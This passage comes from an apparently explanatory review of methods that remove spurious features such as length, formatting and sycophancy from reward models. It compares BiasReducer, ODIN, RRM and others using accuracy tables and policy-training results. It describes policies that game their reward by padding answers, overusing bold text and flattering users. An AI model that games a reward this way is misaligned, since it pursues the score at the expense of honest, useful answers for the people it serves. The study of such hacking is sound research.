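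BiasReducer edits only a reward model's last layer, which converts the model's internal representation of a response into a score. Liu and colleagues first train an encoder to recognise seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each feature, they find the direction in the representation that varies with that feature, then reduce the last layer's weight in that direction while limiting how far accuracy may fall on ordinary preference pairs. Given a new dataset, the program checks which features affect the scores most and applies the matching edits, without using preference labels from that dataset.

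Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent on the hard part of RM-Bench and from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent on Arena votes selected because style conflicted with the preferred answer. Such a test set can reveal a bias towards style but not an overcorrection, because a model that penalised formatting would also score higher on it.

### A direct test on policies

Liu and colleagues also trained two policies on an original reward model and on its edited version, which few of the other studies did. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the policies' answers.

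| Policy and reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary wordiness | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
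| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original reward added 57 words to the average Qwen answer, while training on the edited reward added 11, and quality was no lower with the edit. If the AI judge favours longer answers, the edited reward's advantage in quality may be larger than the table shows. However, the experiment covers only one reward model, and the ratings of wordiness and sycophancy measure faults that the edits were designed to remove.

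### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the remedies by what the developer must know beforehand, how accuracy changed on data the researchers had not altered to oppose the shortcut, and whether the researchers trained a policy.

| Remedy | Must the developer name the feature? | Accuracy on ordinary data | Policy trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RRM* | No | Rose on RewardBench | Yes, with a higher win rate after length correction |
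| Tie training | For edited ties, yes | Unchanged on hotels | Only to choose between given options |
| Style-debiased DPO | No, but a judge must recognise equally correct answers | Rose on both tests | Yes, tested for factual accuracy |
| Relabelling | No, but someone must decide which labels are wrong | Roughly unchanged outside safety | No |
| ODIN | Yes | Hardly changed in Zhang and colleagues' version | Yes, with less growth in length |
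| Ye and colleagues' penalty | Yes | Rose on RewardBench | Yes, with a higher win rate |
| DynaCF | Yes, to write the rules | Rose on RewardBench | No |
| SteerRM | Yes | Fell by about 1 point when styles matched | No |
| BiasReducer | It chooses from a fixed list | Kept within a set limit | Yes, with less wordiness and sycophancy |

A higher win rate is weaker evidence about reward hacking than a direct count of padding or flattery, because Zhang and colleagues' policies won more often even as they learned to overuse bold text.

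Methods that don't require naming the shortcut feature still depend on another judgment. *RRM* assumes that two off-topic answers are equally bad, and style-debiased DPO relies on an AI judge to decide which answers are factually correct. If that judge favors a certain style, the bias can get back into the training data through the reversed labels.

### Lost information and substitute shortcuts

The main argument against removing spurious features is that they often carry real information. In the earlier example of a reward model with a noisy estimate of quality, using length helped while the correlation between length and quality was 0.5, but did harm once the correlation disappeared. The models with and without length perform equally well when the correlation falls to about 0.28.

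Whether to remove length as a feature depends on how much its correlation with answer quality will weaken. Length may be worth keeping in a reward model that only ranks answers from familiar chatbots. The case for removing it is much stronger when the reward model is used to train a policy, because the policy can weaken the correlation by adding words that contribute nothing.

A remedy can remove useful information, as editing the Tulu model with another model's features did. With DynaCF and tie training, accuracy stayed the same when the shortcut still favoured the right answer, so this loss is avoidable in some settings.

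A reward model can also shift to a different shortcut. Suppose confidence, like length, has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and the reward model measures quality with the same noise as before. The table gives the best weights for predicting quality.

| Features available | Quality reading | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, with a correlation of 0.25 between them | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
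| Both, with a correlation of 0.9 between them | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Length removed | 0.43 | – | 0.29 |

When a developer retrains a reward model without length, the weight on confidence rises only slightly if the two features are weakly related, but nearly doubles if they usually occur together. Editing a finished model does not make it learn new weights, although a policy can still exploit the features that the edit left alone.

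Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made answers more confident. The policy may have substituted one shortcut for another, though shortening alone could explain some of the change. BiasReducer's results are some evidence against such substitution, because wordiness and sycophancy fell together, but its encoder had been trained to recognise both. A better test would be to search the policy's answers for habits that nobody had listed, using an automatic method such as Movva and colleagues', and compare those answers with ones from a policy trained on the original reward.
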